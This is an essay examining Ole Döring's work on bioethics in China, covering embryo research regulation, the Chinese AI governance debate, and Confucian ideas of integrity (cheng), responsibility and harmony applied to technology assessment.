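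Döring does find some common ground. He describes a moral "Rubicon" that even researchers recognised, a rule against implanting an embryo in a womb after altering its natural constitution. He also writes that people in China tend to distrust biomedical interference with human nature. He criticises others for such generalisations about a whole culture, and he cites no survey to support this one. Still, it does not contradict his main claim, because people can share a taboo without sharing a doctrine about embryos.

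National guidelines that came into force in January 2004 allowed scientists to take stem cells from surplus fertility-clinic embryos and from cloned ones, within a limit of 14 days, but not to clone humans for reproduction. The guidelines also banned combining human gametes (eggs or sperm) with those of another species. It was unclear whether this ban covered Sheng's method, because she used nuclei from body cells, which are not gametes.

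Döring warns against reading such rules as an expression of Chinese culture. China adopted them largely to match international standards, and Western bioethics laws, too, are recent, incomplete and partly the result of lobbying and political accident. The law also let couples decide what happened to their surplus embryos, which left room for different convictions. At Lu's clinic, most couples gave them to research, often out of gratitude. Elsewhere, researchers rarely obtained an explicit and voluntary donation. In 2003, Döring had already reported doubts about whether China was prepared to embrace the standards it claimed to have adopted.

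### State power and the debate on AI

These failures of enforcement support an objection to Döring. If few people can act on their dissent, official doctrine may matter more than the variety of opinion around it. Döring himself says that science in China is free only as long as its rulers find this convenient. In 2004 he saw no independent ethical supervision, no developed civil society and no strong moral authority, such as a church, that could compete with the Party.

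The best recent evidence for the objection concerns AI, which Döring does not discuss. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, describes the Chinese debate as having many participants, as Döring does. The science ministry's AI governance committee had seven members, including executives of the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Academy of Social Sciences, called for public oversight. In 2019 a citizen sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. Lawmakers then tightened the rules on biometric data.

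But all this happens within strict limits. The new data rules restrict companies but leave the government almost free to collect what it wants for policing. Megvii published ethical principles and set up an ethics committee, yet MERICS lists it among firms associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. One foreign expert whom the company named as a committee member says he never joined. MERICS concludes that political interests outweigh ethical ones, and that the Party claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective.

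Party documents are therefore a better guide than philosophers to how the police in Xinjiang will use cameras, but they are a poor guide to what Chinese people think is right. Döring disputes the Party's claim to speak for the man who sued the wildlife park, who belongs to Chinese moral culture as much as the officials do.

### Is there a Confucian-Communist mainstream?

A different objection is that China has a moral mainstream even though its people disagree. The political theorist Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, calls it "Confucian Communism". The political system is officially Marxist but increasingly draws on Confucian values for its legitimacy. Bell grants that both traditions are diverse, and relies on what he considers their core commitments. These are the Confucian view that a good life consists of humane and harmonious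 relationships, starting with the family, and the communist view that it consists of creative work while machines do the necessary labour.

Bell applies both ideals to AI. Confucians would welcome self-driving cars because passengers could talk to their families, and communists would welcome them because passengers could write or paint. Robot carers are more difficult because Confucians would worry that old people might become attached to them, so Bell suggests that designers could make the robots ugly. He thinks Confucians would accept an AI teacher only where no human teacher is available.

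His proposal shows that a tradition can guide design without being uniform. It is much weaker as a description of what people in China believe, because the essay offers no evidence about how many of them hold these ideals. A state that looks for legitimacy in a tradition also has reason to be selective about it. In the 2023 Table.Media profile, Döring said that even in China people remember only the canonised part of early philosophy.

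Chinese philosophers also disagree about what Bell attributes to Confucians. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro 2026) surveys Chinese writing on AI ethics. Liu JeeLoo wants to build Confucian virtues into social robots and proposes a rule that robots must help people who are trying to improve morally. Gan Chunsong is much more cautious, arguing that learning involves joy and frustration, which AI lacks, and that education loses its social function when people hand it over to machines. Bell's Confucian would side with Gan. Li Chenyang goes further than Liu and thinks Confucianism could accept AI systems as moral agents, since it already allows for different degrees of moral attainment.

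Song Bing combines harmony with Buddhist compassion as basic values for AI, while Robin Wang argues from Daoism that AI cannot grasp *ziran*, the spontaneity of things happening by themselves. The positions Di Toro collects do not form one doctrine, although she sometimes refers to a single "Chinese ethical approach".

Even a shared word can have different uses. Official Chinese documents call for harmony between humans and machines. Di Toro considers this consistent with Confucian teaching, whereas MERICS suspects it may be meant to prepare society for more monitoring. Finding out what a ministry means by harmony requires looking at what the ministry does, even though philosophers can explain what the word meant to Confucius.

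### Which voices should a regulator follow?

A regulator who accepts all this cannot settle a question by appealing to "the Chinese view", but still has to write a rule. Döring suggests that law should organise disagreement so that people can live with it peacefully and keep arguing. This works for surplus embryos, because each couple can follow its own convictions, but not for human-rabbit hybrids or cameras in a railway station, where one side's view has to prevail.

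The scientist who wanted to do the experiment prompted Shanghai's draft rules, which would allow it. Döring observes that researchers strongly influenced Chinese regulation generally, and that they had a monopoly on expertise because competent independent supervision was lacking, which created conflicts of interest. Inviting more experts would not help much if all of them had something to gain.

This gives the regulator a reason to ask what each adviser stands to gain, and to seek out those who bear the risks, such as women who provide eggs or people whose faces a camera records. Public opinion matters too, if only because a rule that most people reject will be hard to enforce. In 2004 Döring thought the most important thing still missing was reliable evidence of what people in China wanted and thought.

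## Integrity, responsibility and harmony as guides for technology

A regulator who asks advisers what they stand to gain still depends on their honesty, because outsiders seldom know enough to check the science. In his later work, Döring addresses this problem with *cheng* (誠), a Confucian term that many translators render as "sincerity" but he prefers to translate as "integrity". He treats it as a demand on the individual and has also proposed it as a standard for assessing technology.

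### What *cheng* means

In *Supplementing Ames on Creativity*, Li (2018), who also takes part in the debate on Confucianism and AI, quotes the philosopher Zhang Dainian, who called *cheng* "the most unintelligible concept in Chinese philosophy". Li discusses two classic texts that use the word differently. The *Great Learning* describes making one's intentions *cheng*, and the early translator James Legge's "sincerity" fits well. In the *Zhongyong* (often called the *Doctrine of the Mean*), *cheng* is the way of Heaven. Sincerity is a state of mind, so it is hard to see how Heaven could have it. Legge admitted that no single English word was a complete equivalent.

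Donald Munro and A. C. Graham translated *cheng* 誠 as "integrity". Graham derived the word from its homophone *cheng* 成, "becoming whole", and Munro understood it as a completeness in which nothing natural is missing or fake. D. C. Lau translated it as "being true". Roger Ames and David Hall chose "creativity", because becoming whole is a process and people who go through it also change those around them. Li accepts that *cheng* is creative but thinks Ames reduces persons to relationships and constant change. Li draws on Heidegger to combine truth, creativity and reality in his own account of *cheng*, which he considers the authentic way of being human.

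In *The Confucian Concept of "Cheng" (Integrity) in Relation to Publicity and Justice* (2016), Döring places *cheng* where intention meets practice. *Cheng* connects a person's inner and outer acts, relates both to *ren* (humaneness) and *yi* (righteousness), and so gives direction to anyone who wants to become a *junzi* (exemplary person). Suppose a researcher asks a volunteer for a blood sample. Deciding why to run the study is an inner act, and explaining it to the volunteer is an outer one. If the researcher explains everything correctly but secretly plans to sell the data, the inner act does not match the outer one, and the researcher lacks integrity.

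Because *cheng* is linked to *ren* and *yi*, it also requires more than consistency. A scientist who openly pursues fame at any cost is consistent, but does not have *cheng*. The classics support Döring here. In a passage of Mencius that Li discusses, people who do not understand goodness cannot be true to themselves, and in the *Zhongyong* the person who works towards *cheng* chooses the good and holds on to it. But integrity does not settle what is good in a disputed case, so the embryo researchers Sheng Huizhen and Lu Guangxiu could both have had it and still disagreed about embryos.

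*Cheng* has a private side, which Döring connects with *shen du* (慎獨), watching over oneself when alone. The *Great Learning* contrasts the *junzi* with a petty person who misbehaves in private and pretends to be good in company, and it warns that what is truly within will show on the outside. The public side concerns a person's role in society, which Döring discusses in terms of publicity and justice. He concludes that *cheng* fits a maxim ethics, which judges the principle on which a person acts, if that ethics expressly requires publicity and justice. Kant proposed a similar test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that a principle affecting other people's rights is wrong if admitting to it publicly would defeat one's own purpose.

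Private scrutiny and publicity make up for each other's weaknesses. Only the researcher knows about a motive she has never mentioned, but a colleague may notice when she is deceiving herself. However, publicity helps only where colleagues are free to object, and in 2004 Döring found no independent ethical supervision in China.

### Integrity as an indicator

Technology assessors use indicators to represent aspects of a technology's effects. In *Indicators in Technology Assessment*, Boavida and Böschen argue that the choice of indicators is never neutral. Chemical regulators, for example, used to look at damage, with indicators such as toxicity. From the 2000s they also looked at hazards, such as how long a substance persists in the environment. A chemical that never breaks down but has harmed nobody so far scores worse on the newer indicators than on the older ones. Boavida and Böschen therefore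 want assessors to state the values behind their choice of indicator and the methods they use to observe it.

At a panel that the two organised in Berlin in 2015, Döring proposed using integrity as an indicator in technology assessment. In his chapter for the proceedings, *Integrity as an Indicator in Technology Assessment*, he aims to make assessment rely less on numbers and formal checks and give more weight to qualitative evidence. The idea grew out of Chinese and European work on the governance of health research, and he presents it as the outline of a research programme.

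For an individual researcher, the indicator would detect what Boavida and Böschen call secondary interests, such as ideology, administration, commerce or utility. Utility may be on this list because researchers who have promised a useful result have a reason to find one. Its inclusion is otherwise surprising, since the public pays for medical research largely in the hope of benefiting from it.

Döring connects these motives with quality assurance in organisations, meaning an institution's checks on its own work. He writes of "adherence-based governance", which presumably means that institutions mainly check whether people follow the rules. He wants such a system to include a professional programme of self-cultivation, so that researchers also work on their reasons for following the rules. According to Boavida and Böschen's report of his talk, this requires open discussion across disciplines,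 a definition of quality in advance, and attention to science as a process. Döring would keep metrics but combine them with judgements of quality.

A formal check of Megvii, the Chinese facial recognition company, would give it credit for its published principles and its ethics committee. An assessor interested in integrity might ask whether the committee could stop a sale, who chose its members, and what happened to employees who objected.

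Integrity is hard to observe, though, because much of it concerns what people do when nobody is watching. If grants depended on it, applicants would have a reason to fake it. Döring's preference for discussion reduces this risk, since pretending is harder under questioning than on a form. But discussion also gives more power to the assessors, who have secondary interests of their own.

Boavida and Böschen warn that regularly using indicators can silently spread the values built into them. Döring might want something close to this for integrity, as long as people adopt the value and don't just learn to display its outward signs.

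### Stem cells and genetic screening

Döring had already set out a broader method in *Assessing Ethics in an Emerging Bio-Technology Field*, a chapter he wrote after a 2013 conference in Prague for its proceedings, *Technology Assessment and Policy Areas of Great Transitions*, edited by Michalek, Hebáková and colleagues (2014). The chapter's subtitle mentions two Chinese cases, stem cell research and genetic screening. Döring uses them to illustrate the method and leaves specifically Chinese themes aside, so the chapter contains no findings about particular laboratories or screening programmes in China.

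Döring begins by asking where a technology emerges. Its designers largely decide what it is for while it is in the laboratory, but they lose much of their control once patients, officials and companies find other uses for it in society. Doctors can develop a genetic test to detect disease, for example, and parents can then use it to learn the sex of a fetus. Assessors therefore have to study the setting as well as the technology. Döring is interested in China because both are changing quickly there, and he explicitly does not treat the country as a distinct cultural entity.

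Döring starts with practical questions. He asks which ethical concerns people raise and how they rank them, for example whether they put the welfare of research subjects before the expected benefit to the economy. He also asks who is driving the technology, what they want, how much influence professional groups have, and what view of human beings underlies the debate. The answers lead to new hypotheses, which assessors then check in another round. Ideas about the influence of culture should result from this process rather than be assumed at the start.

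Döring's main concern with stem cells is what the technology does. It intervenes in basic biological functions, and descendants may inherit the effects, so it matters who controls the knowledge and who decides what it means. With screening, he asks what people do with the technology. Laboratories produce data, doctors use the data to make a diagnosis, and families, employers or governments may then base decisions on it. Döring describes this as a contrast between the power to manipulate life and the power to interpret it. Biological facts alone cannot justify a value judgement in either case.

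The most disputable part of the argument concerns embryos. Döring holds that there is no objective and abstract truth about their moral status, and that a pluralistic process should manage the disagreement reasonably and peacefully. People who believe that an embryo is a human being with a right to life will not accept this as a neutral starting point, because in their view the process lets some people vote on the lives of others. Döring could answer that no society has found a way to prove either side right, which would be a good reason for a peaceful procedure but would not show that there is no truth about the embryo's status.

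### Responsibility

Döring's idea of responsibility requires people to answer for their own actions, which leaves researchers less room to hand moral questions over to committees or rules. A researcher with an approved protocol may feel that the ethics committee has taken over the moral question. In Shanghai, scientists used the local rules on embryo research to certify that their work was sound.

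He explains the idea most clearly in *Teaching Medical Ethics in China* (2003). Obeying a superior can be prudent, he writes, but it "can not satisfy the demands of ethics". Doctors should be determined to do the right thing, and should not act mainly to obey, avoid trouble or gain an advantage. He is writing about authority here, but his thin theory implies the same about culture. A norm has no authority merely because it belongs to a culture, so following one's culture is not an excuse either. A doctor who hides a diagnosis has to explain why this is good for the patient, and cannot just appeal to Chinese custom.

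This view of responsibility led Döring to criticise how Chinese universities taught medical ethics. The subject was compulsory, classes had up to 300 students, and courses stressed correct ideological thinking. Döring calls this style "moral preaching" and concedes that it suits those in charge because it is convenient, sends a clear message and shows who has power. But students who only absorb what the teacher tells them get no practice in judging for themselves. Teachers can also use their rank to hide incompetence until students notice it.

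In August 2002 he and Du Zhizheng tried an alternative in Dalian. They invited 30 teachers from 27 medical universities and schools in 18 provinces to a one-week course, with nine ethicists from China, Germany, New Zealand and the United States. Small groups worked on a case or a theory, defended their conclusions and criticised those of others. The class also discussed the American "Dax case", in which doctors kept treating a badly burned man who wanted them to stop. The organisers asked participants to see the teacher as a partner in solving problems, much as a patient might see a good doctor.

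Teaching individuals to take responsibility does little to reduce the pressures on them. A young doctor whose hospital earns money from unnecessary scans can refuse to order one, but may lose the job, and the hospital will find somebody else. Döring partly allows for this when he argues that a society must either leave medicine to the market, in which case legal and technical training would be enough, or choose a humane medicine in which ethics limits commercial interests. Only the second would give the doctor some protection.

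### Harmony

Döring does not seem to have emphasized harmony (*he*, 和), which is probably the Confucian ideal that outsiders know best. None of the titles in the selected list of his publications that Freie Universität Berlin posted in 2015 mentions it, though he may discuss it in some of the works. The Prague chapter does not use the word, but Döring comes close to the idea there when he says that ethics should aim at "robust conditions to lead good lives" rather than at moral consensus.

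This is closer to the classical meaning than many official uses of the word. According to *Analects* 13.23, the *junzi* harmonises and does not merely agree, while the petty person agrees and does not harmonise. Wong (2011), in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, explains the difference with classical analogies from cooking, music and health. A good soup needs different ingredients, each adding its own flavour without overpowering the rest. Harmony therefore requires difference, and an official who silences critics in its name achieves only sameness (*tong*, 同). Wong adds that harmony rules out unprincipled compromise, and that people have to keep working at it because circumstances change.

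The soup is a less comfortable model for a society, because somebody has to decide each person's role. Wong says harmony requires the parts to perform their proper roles. A nurse who publicly contradicts the senior surgeon may upset the harmony of the ward or contribute to it, depending on what people take a nurse's role to be.

Wong uses harmony, *dao* (the Way) and personhood to sketch a Confucian ethics of technology. He acknowledges that there are many Confucianisms and looks for basics that most of them can share. *Dao* provides the general aim, a good human life, without separating what is right from what is good. Harmony requires continual adjustment between people, society and technology instead of a final verdict on each device. Wong holds that people become persons through their relationships and roles, so he asks whether a technology helps them fulfil those roles. To assess online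 friendship, for example, he would start from what friends owe each other. He also mentions a telepresence robot, which could extend what grandparents can do for their grandchildren from a distance.

Like Döring, Wong cares about practice and self-cultivation and distrusts mechanical rules. They differ more over the individual. Wong writes that human beings are not born persons and can lose their personhood by failing in their roles. A parent who gives a child no love or care is, from the Confucian perspective, merely a beast. Döring's idea of dignity protects patients unconditionally, whatever they have achieved. The two positions are compatible if Wong uses "person" only as a term of moral praise. They would clash if a hospital used the term to decide whom to protect, because newborn babies and people with severe dementia fulfil few roles.

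In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong later argued that attempts to apply Confucian values to technology had paid too little attention to ritual (*li*, 禮). Ritual concerns how people do things as well as what they do. In a care home, this would mean considering how a nurse uses a monitoring device, not only whether the device is safe.

Bay (2021), in *Four challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology*, doubts that such proposals are ready for use. He questions whether Confucian virtue ethics applies to technology at all and whether it can handle collective ethical problems. He also thinks technology companies are already too confident in what they know, and that Confucian virtue ethics could make them more so. Possible results include stronger hierarchies, wider inequality, more prediction and collection of personal data, and harm to privacy and democracy. Bay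 wants supporters of Confucian ethics to deal with these problems before anyone bases guidelines or regulation on it, but he does not reject it outright.

The worry about overconfidence applies to integrity too. Executives who examine their consciences and find no fault may trust themselves with even more of their users' data. Döring's requirement of publicity offers some protection because it requires them to explain their reasons to people who may disagree. Wong's sketch is more vulnerable to the objection about hierarchy because it gives roles so much weight. He could reply that harmony forbids any part to dominate the others, but a company can easily claim to meet this condition while its managers make all the decisions.

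### What Confucian sources add

In the 2023 Table.Media profile, Döring said that basic moral assumptions in China and Europe do not seriously differ. This raises an awkward question about his decades of work on Confucian texts, because if the assumptions are the same, Europeans seem not to need Confucius and Chinese doctors could just as well read Kant.

After the Dalian course, Döring had already reported that basic moral intuitions seemed uncontroversial. Everyone agreed, for example, that a doctor's first concern is the wellbeing of the individual patient. Participants began to disagree when they discussed particular measures, and the Chinese participants also disagreed among themselves. Some wanted to respect the individual's decision in all circumstances, some wanted to leave room for medical paternalism, and others stressed social justice and the patient's responsibility to family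 or society. Thirty teachers who had signed up for a course on medical ethics are not a representative sample of China, but their discussion shows how people can share basic moral intuitions and still need help working out what follows from them.

Döring holds that an argument's origin has no bearing on whether it is good, so Confucian sources can help by supplying ideas but not by adding authority. One such idea is *shen du*, which concerns how people become reliable when no committee is watching, something a list of principles does little to explain. It isn't exclusively Chinese, since Europeans also have a long tradition of thinking about virtue and conscience. Wong cautions that his contrast between Confucian and "typical Western" theories has many exceptions.

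Döring claims that reviving Confucian ideas of knowledge could also benefit science as a whole, by strengthening motives for research other than usefulness. In the Prague chapter he recalls Confucian programmes of learning such as *ge wu zhi zhi*, extending knowledge by investigating things, and *zheng ming*, the rectification of names. He thinks these are closer to the German idea of *Wissenschaft*, which includes the humanities and critical reflection, than to the narrower English "science". In his view, China became more vulnerable to research that serves only practical or powerful interests when it adopted the modern word *kexue* for science and gave up Confucian ideas of knowledge after the end of the empire. Döring admits that he knows of no systematic study of how these differences affected Chinese culture. He also sees the same narrowing of research in much of the world, including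 places that never had a Confucian tradition, so the change of vocabulary may explain little of it.

Familiar words may also motivate people better. A Chinese laboratory director could dismiss a demand for openness as foreign, but would find that harder if the demand came with a reference to the *Zhongyong*. The reference would not make the demand more valid, but it might make the director more likely to act on it. The Dalian course could have tested whether it does. Döring's paper records that some participants asked for more time, more frequent meetings and more theory, but not what they or their students did differently afterwards.
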